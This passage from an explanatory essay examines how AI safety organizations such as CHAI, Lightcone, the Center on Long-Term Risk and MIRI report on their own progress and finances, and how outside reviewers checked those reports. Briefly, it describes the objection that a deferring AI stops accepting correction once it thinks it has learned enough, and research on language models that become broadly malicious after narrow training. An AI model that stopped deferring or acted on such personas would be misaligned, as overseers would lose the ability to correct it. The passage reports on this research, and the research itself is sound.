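Two of the policy claims were exaggerated. Russell and his staff wrote that his involvement had been "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classed as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. That was true of a draft at most, and legislators left social media recommender systems off the high-risk list when they passed the Act in 2024. Russell and his staff also wrote that a CHAI scientist had co-written a brief in a US Supreme Court case about online recommendations, after which the Court "ultimately agreed" that making platforms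 liable for their users' speech was the wrong way to regulate AI. But in that case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, the justices declined to decide how the law protecting platforms applied.

The report also leaves out a dispute about the central idea. In October 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explained MIRI's objection to a wide audience. MIRI argued that a machine that defers to people because it expects to learn from them has no more reason to defer once it has learned all it thinks it can, even if its best guess about what they want is badly wrong. Russell had conceded something close to this in 2020, but in 2023 he neither answered the objection nor repeated the concession.

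In December 2026 the 2023 report was still the only annual report listed in the menu on CHAI's website. CHAI does not appear to have published an anniversary account of its first ten years. For its tenth annual workshop, it invited about 250 people to a retreat on the California coast in June, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). The discussions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

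### An earlier example from Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford, reported on itself in much the same way. In its review of 2016, the institute counted around 2,500 mentions in the media and more than 100 articles about a single paper, on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. It added that the founders of the AI company DeepMind had pinned tweets about the paper. It named dozens of governments, companies and conferences that its staff had dealt with, but seldom said what came of the contact. In one exception, it reported that a committee of the British Parliament had cited a researcher's evidence when recommending a standing commission on AI.

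The institute was more open than CHAI about money. It reported £1.4 million in new pledges and named a donor who would pay one philosopher's salary for five years. But it did not compare the year with earlier goals or report anything that had gone wrong. It mentioned in one sentence that three people had left, without giving reasons.

So CHAI is not the only center that writes this way. Stanford's AI institute has a much broader purpose, but *HAI Annual Reports* also introduces its 2025 report with the phrase "significant period of growth". Two safety centers and a brief look at a third institute can't show that all universities write like this, particularly as the two centers worked on the same problems and read each other's papers.

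University researchers can write more critically about their own institutions once they no longer need to raise money for them. Sandberg (2024) wrote *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* after Oxford closed the institute in 2024. He called this history an "epitaph" and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. He also admitted that the institute had put too little effort into its relations with the university, a serious failing given that Oxford closed it.

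### Why the setting matters

A center with five-year grants does not have to explain every December why it missed the previous December's target. CHAI makes little effort to attract small donors. Its *Donate* page gives a link, a postal address and instructions for writing a check, but no reasons to donate. The $46,000 that arrived on Giving Tuesday in 2020 went to a partner charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and was about 2 percent of what Open Philanthropy's renewal provides in a year. CHAI has few of the kind of readers for whom MIRI and 80,000 Hours wrote their most revealing reviews.

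Academics also measure success differently. CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences because it wanted ordinary AI researchers to take safety seriously. That was a sensible way to pursue the goal Open Philanthropy was funding. But reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, not whether the research program is making AI safer, so a center could publish 50 good papers on an approach that will never be used.

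Professors and students at a university center also choose much of their own work, so there may be no single project for a director to declare a failure, as Soares did at MIRI. Declaring one a failure would hurt students about to apply for jobs with theses on the subject. And a public document from a famous university is partly an advertisement to future students, officials and donors.

CHAI's best defense is that it publishes its research, so nobody has to rely on the progress reports. MIRI's donors had no such record of the secret work it began in 2017. CHAI is also franker in its papers than in its reports. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which Russell and Dragan wrote with several colleagues, describes earlier assistance games as small, with unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Some of those games were CHAI's own. The new paper uses the video game Minecraft, with about 10<sup>400</sup>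 possible goals, which is an advance in scale.

Progress has been slower on proofs, although CHAI has used the word "provably" about its aims for years. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), earlier methods worked well in tests, but finding learning algorithms that provably play these games optimally was still an open problem. The paper offers methods for one type of assistance game, in which the players communicate. Both papers credit a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues, alongside the 2016 paper by Russell's group, with introducing assistance games. In the 2020 overview, Russell traced them only to his own group's work.

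Peer review probably explains some of this difference. Reviewers who know a field will object if authors exaggerate their earlier results or ignore other people's, but nobody reviews a progress report this way. The reply therefore works for specialists, who can judge CHAI's research better than they could judge MIRI's. Even specialists can't learn from the papers which ideas CHAI dropped or what the successful ones cost. A donor with $500 and no training in game theory would have to find the admission about lemons and gemstones in the related-work section of a technical paper.

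## Lightcone and the Center on Long-Term Risk: appeals under financial pressure

Unlike CHAI, Lightcone has had to ask the public for much of its budget. It had about $200,000 in the bank when Oliver Habryka, who runs it, opened an appeal in November 2024. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), he wrote that Lightcone needed to raise $3 million "to survive the next 12 months". The first million would keep it going until the following May, the second would cover an interest payment in November, and the third would take it to the end of that year.

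The sum was unusually large because two annual interest payments on Lighthaven, Lightcone's Berkeley campus, fell in the same year. Each was $1 million, and Lightcone had postponed the 2024 payment to March 2025. Habryka expected to need only about $2 million a year after that.

Lightcone Infrastructure's drive closed in January 2025 with a little over $2.1 million. Lightcone then told donors that it expected some difficulties, but that with less than $2 million it would probably have closed or made very extensive cuts. That threshold was a third lower than the amount it had earlier said it needed to survive.

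Habryka overstated the consequence of missing the target, but his estimate of the need was accurate. Lightcone used $3.1 million of donations in 2025, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another funder gave more in the middle of the year. He had also disclosed in a footnote that Lightcone owned a building next door worth about $1 million and was trying to borrow against it.

### Why the money ran out

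Habryka attributed the shortage mainly to changes in three funding sources. The FTX Future Fund no longer existed, and Lightcone had paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $1.7 million, about half of what it had received from FTX, and had also paid legal fees. Good Ventures would no longer pay for grants to Lightcone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could still fund Lightcone, but about half of its recommenders had to abstain because they were friends with Lightcone's staff. Tallinn had also advanced part of the money for the FTX settlement, and was withholding half of the fund's future grants to Lightcone until he recovered $1.29 million.

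These setbacks were serious, but Lightcone's own decisions had made them more dangerous. It had bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. FTX never paid for Lighthaven directly but had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Habryka originally expected the campus to lose $1 million a year. He told a commenter that missing the mortgage payments would mean something close to bankruptcy, and that even letting go of a third of the core staff would cut spending by only about 20 percent. In the appeal, he called the campus an achievement he was "intensely proud of".

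Pollock pointed out in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* that the three funders had dominated Lightcone's income, with more than $8 million coming from Open Philanthropy alone. Habryka came closest to blaming one of his own decisions for the crisis a year later, when he wrote in a comment that he "pretty intensely" regretted relying so much on Open Philanthropy.

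He also told donors that none of Lightcone's old funders had come to think it less cost-effective. The record is more mixed. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) reports grants of $2,960,000 over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory new projects. Open Philanthropy was therefore already ending its support for part of Lightcone's work, and it did not publish a reason. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of these grants, commented under the 2024 appeal that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. But Rose had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects and was not sure whether Open Philanthropy would have kept funding Lightcone if free to do so.

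### Putting a number on past impact

Habryka wrote, though without great confidence, that he knew of no organization more cost-effective than Lightcone at reducing existential risk from AI in the previous five years. His best evidence came from two surveys in which Open Philanthropy asked people doing promising work what had helped them. After the 2020 survey, which had about 200 respondents, Open Philanthropy calculated how much each organization had spent per point of impact, giving more weight to people whose work it valued more. LessWrong had spent $46 per point, 80,000 Hours $88 and CFAR $273.

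Habryka's only data for 2023 were counts of how often respondents named each influence among their top four, rounded to the nearest five. He divided these counts by rough budgets and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours, a difference small enough that the rounding alone could reverse the order. He called the calculation "an abuse of numbers" and said only that Lightcone looked competitive with the best.

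Rose found the method broadly sensible but raised two problems. The survey was unlikely to include people whom LessWrong had harmed or put off. It also measured the average effect of a dollar, but donors need to know the effect of an additional dollar. Rose guessed that extra money loses its effect faster at LessWrong than at many other groups, because users write most of a forum's content for free. LessWrong's lead over 80,000 Hours in 2020 was less than twofold, so a moderate difference in how quickly extra money loses its effect would erase it.

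Habryka also compared LessWrong with commercial websites. Advertisements on its 20 million yearly page views would earn about $40,000, while buying 20 million clicks at $2 each would cost $40 million. He offered such figures as sanity checks, but these two differ by a factor of a thousand, so a donor cannot use them to judge whether the forum is worth its cost of over $1 million a year.

Habryka had better data on Lighthaven. Lightcone had asked organizations it knew well for the most they would pay to hold an event there, estimated its own extra cost, and charged the midpoint between the two. On average, the most they would pay was twice the extra cost. A client willing to pay $20,000 for an event that cost Lightcone an extra $10,000 would be charged $15,000, so the event was worth 1.33 times its price. Habryka applied that ratio to all of Lighthaven's expected revenue of $2.8 million and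 concluded that anyone willing to fund the organizations that met there should think the campus worth funding if it cost less than about $3.72 million a year.

A higher stated maximum raised a client's price, so clients had a reason to understate it, and the ratio may be too low. But Habryka used the ratio again in 2025, after Lightcone had switched to more ordinary bargaining. Applied to revenue of $3.1 million, it gave a value of $4.12 million, above costs of $3.6 million. If Lightcone had been capturing three quarters of the gain instead of half, the value would have been about $3.5 million, slightly below costs. Habryka doubted that the new bargaining had won Lightcone a larger share.

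### What readers asked in 2024

One reader pointed out that the six core staff cost about $230,000 each and asked whether Lightcone had considered halving their pay. Habryka answered that it had already done so for six to eight months. He had given up his own salary and donated about $300,000 at the end of 2023. He thought such low pay would eventually drive people away. The budget he posted in the comments apparently assumed normal pay, so part of the $3 million would have gone toward ending the emergency pay cut.

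Another reader, who donated $200, estimated that the forum cost about $1,000 a year for each serious user. Habryka replied that his graphs were misleading because they showed monthly averages of weekly figures. About 230,000 people used the site each month, about 10,000 of them logged in. On the reader's figure of $2 million a year, that is $200 per logged-in user, or about $9 per user overall.

Several people wanted to support only the forum or only the campus, but Habryka said there was no real way to separate them. When a donor worried that most of the money would go to Lighthaven, he replied that this was "backwards", because the campus was close to breaking even apart from the postponed interest. Another commenter included that interest and a share of staff pay, and estimated that Lighthaven would take just under half of the year's donations.

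The sharpest critic argued that LessWrong had grown by taking discussion away from independent blogs. If so, its traffic figures overstated its counterfactual impact. A defender tested this using comment counts from the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly writes on LessWrong. In three months of 2017, before LessWrong's relaunch, 21 posts on his blog drew 284 comments. In 2020, a series of 17 posts drew 259 comments on the blog and another 349 on LessWrong. This is evidence against the critic's claim, but it covers only one writer, whose audience may have grown for other reasons.

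A reader also asked what Lightcone's biggest mistakes of the past two years had been. When no answer came, someone else worried that people might think critical comments were unwelcome. The next reply was that such comments were welcome, but that questions demanding a lot of effort might take a while to answer. Lightcone had quickly answered questions about salaries and costs, which donors needed to judge the emergency. Neither of its appeals includes a list of mistakes like GiveWell's.

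### The second appeal

One donor had predicted in 2024 that rich supporters would prevent bankruptcy but leave Lightcone in "perpetual fundraising mode". A year later it had less than a month's runway and was asking again. Habryka was more precise this time about what each sum would mean:

- Below $1.4 million, he expected to close, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere for LessWrong's archive.
- With $1.4 million, Lightcone could survive by mortgaging the building next door, at a cost of about $70,000 a year in interest plus some lost income.
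- With $2 million, it could continue as before.
- He hoped for $3 million, which would pay for new projects and some reserves.

These thresholds were more useful to donors than the single survival figure of 2024, because they showed what would happen if the drive fell somewhat short. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5 cents to each dollar donated, up to $325,000. The rate would have been 25 cents without the debt to Tallinn.

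Habryka reported that Lighthaven had come "pretty close to breaking even" in 2025, with revenue of about $3.2 million and costs of $3.6 million, a shortfall of $400,000. In the 2024 appeal, he had forecast that both would be about $2.6 million. He noted that about $300,000 of the costs was property tax, which Lightcone might get back. But the 2024 budget already included $300,000 for this tax, so it does not explain why costs were $1 million higher than forecast.

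Several of the 2024 ideas had made little progress, though Habryka had warned that Lightcone might drop any of them. One was a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute. When a reader asked about it, Habryka said he was still thinking about it but no longer liked how he had described it. Another was AI tools for writing and research. Lightcone had worked on them for about two months in late 2024, then stopped because Habryka expected better models to make the work obsolete. The tools were back on the list for 2026.

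Lightcone spent much of the year on other people's publications. It designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Habryka gave Lightcone 30 percent of the credit for the scenario's impact, and noted in a footnote that the AI Futures Project put the share closer to 15 percent.

To value that impact, he compared the 745,423 hours people had spent on the site with the 578,733 hours that 80,000 Hours had reported for its own content. Since 80,000 Hours had a budget of about $15 million, he reasoned, *AI 2027* was worth at least that much, and Lightcone's share would justify its budget two or three times over. But the 80,000 Hours figure was from 2024, when each hour cost the organization $17.94. At that price, the time spent on *AI 2027* was worth $13.4 million, and 15 percent of that is $2 million, enough to justify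 Lightcone's budget once. Both calculations assume that reading the scenario makes the world better, which Habryka said was not obvious.

A donor who had given $100,000 in 2024 gave nothing in 2025 and posted the reasons. The donor was unenthusiastic about campaigns for influence, including Lightcone's website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. Its authors had asked Lightcone to state that they were not endorsing its other work by hiring it. The donor would have preferred that a few people maintain LessWrong while the rest did research or built something new.

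A Lightcone employee replied that there was only a short time in which work to wake up the public about AI would have much effect. The donor answered that AI companies would wake people up anyway, and that the harder problem was having something good to tell them. The two disagreed about what AI safety most lacked, so better accounts would not have settled the matter.

Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, the donation page for this second drive, showed $1,457,155 raised toward the $2 million goal, just above the survival line. The total may not include gifts made other ways. Lighthaven was still operating in June 2026, according to a LessWrong post quoted by CinnasVerses, a commenter on the discussion site Lemmy. The post described the mortgage as a $20 million loan from a philanthropist. If so, the risk of closure depended partly on the patience of one lender, who had already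 agreed to postpone a payment.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk was in no such danger when it asked for $400,000 in December 2025. Cook (2025), in *Center on Long-Term Risk: Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, wrote that the money would pay for expansion and keep reserves at the target of twelve months. The center hoped to hire three to five people and buy computing power. Cook did not say how much the center already had or what it would cut if it raised less than it asked for, so donors could not tell which hires depended on their donations.

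The center had lost two leaders in a year. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over as managing director and research director, but Taylor left in August. Cook reported both departures but gave no reasons. According to the review, the center did less to build a community of people interested in its work because staff had left. Readers cannot tell whether the departures were bad luck or a sign of trouble inside the center.

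Cook presented the narrower research agenda as a choice, writing that the center had "clarified the focus" of its work. The center's appeal for 2023 had described three programs. The largest was about preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Another explored the idea that if people act partly on the values of beings in distant parts of the universe, those beings are more likely to do the same for them. The third looked for overlooked ways to reduce suffering in the long-term future. Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) also took credit for more general research, on subjects from AI timelines to extraterrestrial civilizations.

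By 2025 the center had two main agendas. One was "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every side at least as well off however the bargaining turns out. For example, two systems might agree to simulate a fight and accept the result instead of fighting. The other was the study of how language models acquire malicious personas. Much of the older work continued in some form, but the general research was no longer listed.

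The persona research has the clearest results. The center contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way can become malicious in many others. OpenAI and Anthropic have published follow-up work. The center also led work on inoculation prompting, in which researchers ask for the bad behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. Outsiders can check these claims in published papers, but most of the center's research on when it is safe to intervene remains private.

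The center accepted only four summer fellows in 2025, despite a record number of applications. Cook said this was intentional, to keep the quality of mentoring high. The center was also short of staff, so it may have had no choice. In its appeal for 2023, the center had counted as part of its impact former fellows who went on to other organizations, such as Redwood Research. In 2025 Cook mentioned one fellow whom the center itself had hired.

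Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the center about any of this. The only comment in an archived copy of the 2025 post is an automatic summary, and a list of posts by the Center on Long-Term Risk shows no comments on its 2023 review. Habryka had to defend Lightcone's salaries, prices and traffic figures in public. Fear that Lightcone would close probably explains some of the difference, because it gave readers a reason to ask questions and Habryka a reason to answer them. But Lightcone also runs the forum where it makes its appeals, and thousands of people use what it builds.

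By early December 2026 neither organization appears to have opened a new year-end appeal, though the center posted its 2023 review as late as 13 December. Anthropic went public in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which may have changed Lightcone's funding prospects. In 2025 Habryka had put the chance of a 2026 listing at about 35 percent, and thought Anthropic's employees might then give away billions of dollars a year. But he had also told a commenter that he did not want employees of the leading AI companies to supply more than half of Lightcone's money, because he feared they could pressure it by threatening to withdraw their funding together.

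## Outsiders who checked the claims

In 2016 few donors could tell whether MIRI's mathematics was any good. Open Philanthropy, which was not sure either, arranged an extensive review before deciding how much to give. It published its reasoning because it expected other donors to want a frank assessment.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous eighteen months that it considered especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, which might show what MIRI would gain by hiring more people. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano, one of its own advisers, might have worked on.

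Four of the five papers, including logical induction, were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. One reviewer explained the problem using a digit of pi so far along that nobody knows it. The digit is already fixed, so standard probability theory puts the chance that it is a 7 at either 0 or 100 percent, but a sensible person would say about 10 percent. The fifth was about getting a proof-checking system to reason about its own proofs, which an AI might need to do before rewriting its own code.

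Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) reviewed the papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up its result on logical induction, and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who handled AI risk at Open Philanthropy, assessed that result. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda as a whole.

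The proof-checking paper impressed people most. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer called it an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they did not expect future AI systems to reason by proving theorems.

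Another paper presented a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. A reviewer objected that the method would take impractically long to run, and suspected that nobody using it could tell how close its answer was to the right one. The reviewer, who had looked at a few other MIRI papers, described the researchers as smart but lacking "real computer science sensibilities".

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that MIRI's agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It compared the five results under review to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, though these results were not its whole output. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the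 method later used to build ChatGPT, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that scenario looks much more likely than it did then.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. Its staff thought they could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and they chose the amount they felt best signaled their attitude. They were unsure of their verdict, because few people were qualified to judge the work and Christiano, who had thought about such problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. They also wanted to credit MIRI for writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. To a lesser extent, they considered the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

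### MIRI's reply and a larger grant

MIRI (2016) told its supporters when it announced the grant that the reviews were "generally negative". It thought the reviewers had underrated two of the papers, which had led directly to logical induction. It conceded that its explanations might be weak, or that readers might not see why the results mattered from the papers alone.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, answered the reviewers point by point. He agreed with nearly all of one review, which said a paper added very little to what was already known. Another reviewer had found problems in the main proof of the same paper, and MIRI published clarifications. Soares guessed that most of the remaining disagreement came from two beliefs. He thought people would struggle to make an advanced AI safe without a principled understanding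 of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. Open Philanthropy's advisers were less convinced of both.

Soares had also predicted the reviews before Open Philanthropy sent the papers out. He expected mostly lukewarm reactions and was mostly right. But he gave only a 10 percent chance that outside reviewers would call the proof-checking paper good, and it received the best reviews. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

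MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made progress. If so, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence against its work, but donors also had no practical way to check that work, since few could arrange long conversations with both MIRI and an independent mathematician. One reader of MIRI's 2016 appeal suspected that Open Philanthropy's mixed verdict had made other donors less willing to give.

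About a year later, Open Philanthropy raised its support from $500,000 a year to $1.25 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) attributes the decision largely to one very positive review of logical induction by a highly regarded machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical of MIRI's research. One enthusiastic expert could matter more than several unimpressed ones because Open Philanthropy was betting on a small but real chance that the work would prove extremely valuable.

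MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes this skepticism at length. It appeared three weeks before MIRI's year-end appeal opened, so small donors could read the funder's doubts while deciding whether to give. MIRI also told them that the increase had depended on its ability to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere. Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years. It said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and based the amount on a committee's combined judgments.

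### The Larks comparisons

In December 2016, Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum as Larks, objected that Open Philanthropy had judged MIRI without comparing it to any other charity. Donors choosing between several charities need that comparison. He also disliked the personal ties Open Philanthropy had disclosed, including shared housing. Nobody else seemed to be comparing the charities, so he did it himself every year through 2021.

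Hoskin modeled his reviews on the work of a securities analyst. He read a large share of the papers each group had published that year, judged how useful they were, and asked whether researchers who did not care about safety would have written them anyway. He compared this output with the group's budget, and divided its reserves by its planned spending to estimate how urgently it needed money. He used no formula for the final judgment, and one year he admitted that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

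He relied on the organizations for information about their budgets, reserves and staff changes. He noticed that they were far more willing to tell him about people who had joined than about people who had left. But he gave little weight to the counts of media mentions in some annual reviews, because he could not tell who deserved credit for outreach.

That choice also reflected his opinions. He thought AI safety would succeed mainly by persuading AI researchers through good technical papers, and that campaigning to the general public for AI policy probably did more harm than good. Someone applying his standards today would judge MIRI harshly, because it now spends much of its effort on such campaigning.

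Donors sometimes learned more from Hoskin's reviews than from the organizations' own reports. CHAI left its budget out of its progress reports but gave him the figures. It spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept spending well below plan, and had about $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly six years. Hoskin also reported in 2021 that Oxford had apparently banned the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money, which prevented it from sharing its finances with him. Oxford closed the institute less than three years later.

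Hoskin was skeptical of charities that said they needed much more than about 18 months of reserves. He argued that a charity with a lot of money in the bank has less need to convince donors of its value. The short review that 80,000 Hours published in 2025, when it was not raising money, fits his argument. He called matching grants for a single charity "somewhat dishonest", although he had once funded one himself. He had a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy covering only half of some groups' budgets, which he thought forced them to spend time fundraising and could leave good projects without enough money. Open Philanthropy did this because it thought that relying on one dominant funder makes a group fragile, a problem Lightcone later had.

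In December 2016 he also asked every organization to publish a short document each year with its main goals for the coming year, an account of how well it had met the previous year's goals, and a table of income and spending for three years. Donors could have checked most of the claims in these reviews and appeals more easily if the organizations had done this consistently.

### Judging research that nobody could read

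MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep most of its results private put Hoskin in a difficult position. He did not want to push researchers into publishing something dangerous to raise money. But outsiders can't distinguish a group with valuable secrets from one that has produced nothing, or one whose members enjoy believing they have exciting secrets. He suggested that large donors could read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else. He wrote that if MIRI had such an arrangement, he had not been told about it.

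Hoskin gave the secret program little credit, so his opinion of MIRI had hardly changed when he reviewed it again after it announced that the program had largely failed. Someone who had relied on Soares's reports of steady progress would have had more to reconsider. Hoskin's rule could have been unfair to MIRI if the research had succeeded, but it protected his readers from a claim they could not check.

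The reviews reached people beyond the forum. During MIRI's fundraising shortfall, Bensinger (2016) pointed readers to Hoskin's first review in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*, even though Hoskin had criticized Yudkowsky's side projects as bad for MIRI's reputation. Giving Compass, a website for donors, republished part of a later review. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praises Hoskin for working out where individuals might give, which its author considered much harder than summarizing a year of research.

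By 2021 Hoskin was finding it harder to recommend anything. Companies were doing much of the best research, and many of the nonprofits he admired already had enough money or disclosed too little for him to evaluate them. He gave his own donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers, and published that choice in a simple code so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. He published no review the next year. In a later survey of the field, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin refers to "the late Larks reviews" and explains that directing donations is not his main aim.

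### Mowshowitz and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz revived the donor's guide with long year-end posts in 2024 and 2025. He had been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and had read many groups' applications, so he started with information that Hoskin had to request. He described groups he thought donors should consider and urged readers to apply their own views about what would help. He warned that he had not had time to investigate every promising applicant seriously. He also included his own nonprofit, Balsa Research, and disclosed that it was his.

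The fund's recommenders estimate the value of each additional dollar to an applicant, which usually falls as the grant grows. The first $100,000 might save a group from closing, while the next $100,000 would only pay for a nicer office. In the fund's computer simulation, the recommenders take turns giving small amounts to whichever applicant they think would use the next dollar best. One enthusiastic recommender can therefore win money for a group that the others rate poorly. Open Philanthropy made a similar funding decision in 2017, relying on one person's enthusiasm.

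The fund's 2025 matching grants to MIRI and Lightcone also depended on whether other donors found the two organizations convincing. The published grants show small donors which groups the recommenders valued, but not why. A rule on friendships kept many recommenders from judging Lightcone. The rule limits favoritism, but it also excludes some of the people who know a group best.

### Anonymous critics

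In 2023 a group of anonymous writers published critiques of two newer organizations on the Effective Altruism Forum. The March critique covered Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that experiments with ways to make language models safer. The writers thought Redwood had produced too little for the roughly $21 million it had received, had too few experienced machine learning researchers and engaged too little with other scientists. They also raised concerns about how it treated its staff. Most of the money had come from Open Philanthropy while Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board, so Redwood's main funder was not an independent judge of its work.

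In June the same writers criticized Conjecture, a London company that was trying to combine safety research with a business. They called its research weak, doubted that it had a clear plan for balancing profit and safety, and advised people not to work there. Redwood and Conjecture both saw drafts before publication and replied publicly. Redwood's leaders accepted some of the criticism and disputed other parts.

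Anonymity let the writers criticize groups with close ties to the field's largest funder without risking their own grants or jobs. But readers could not tell whether any of the writers worked for a rival or had a personal grievance, so they had to judge each charge by whatever evidence came with it. This was easier when the charge was about published papers than when it was about working conditions.

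### Who can make an organization correct itself

Named reviewers also had ties to the people they judged. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI before he reviewed its papers for Open Philanthropy. Hoskin had tried to avoid such conflicts, but by 2021 he had many, including some he felt he could not disclose. He told readers to assume he might be biased about every group he covered. Open Philanthropy let MIRI's staff read its assessment before publication, and Hoskin also showed drafts to the organizations he reviewed. This helps catch errors but also gives the organizations a chance to argue for gentler wording.

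Cotra's interviews led 80,000 Hours to correct its claims about its impact, the clearest case of an outside check changing an organization's account of itself. She worked for 80,000 Hours' largest funder and could question the people concerned, while Hoskin had to rely mainly on published papers and the figures that organizations chose to send him. MIRI changed its account less after Open Philanthropy's review. It passed the reviewers' doubts on to its supporters and clarified a faulty proof, but kept its own higher opinion of the research.
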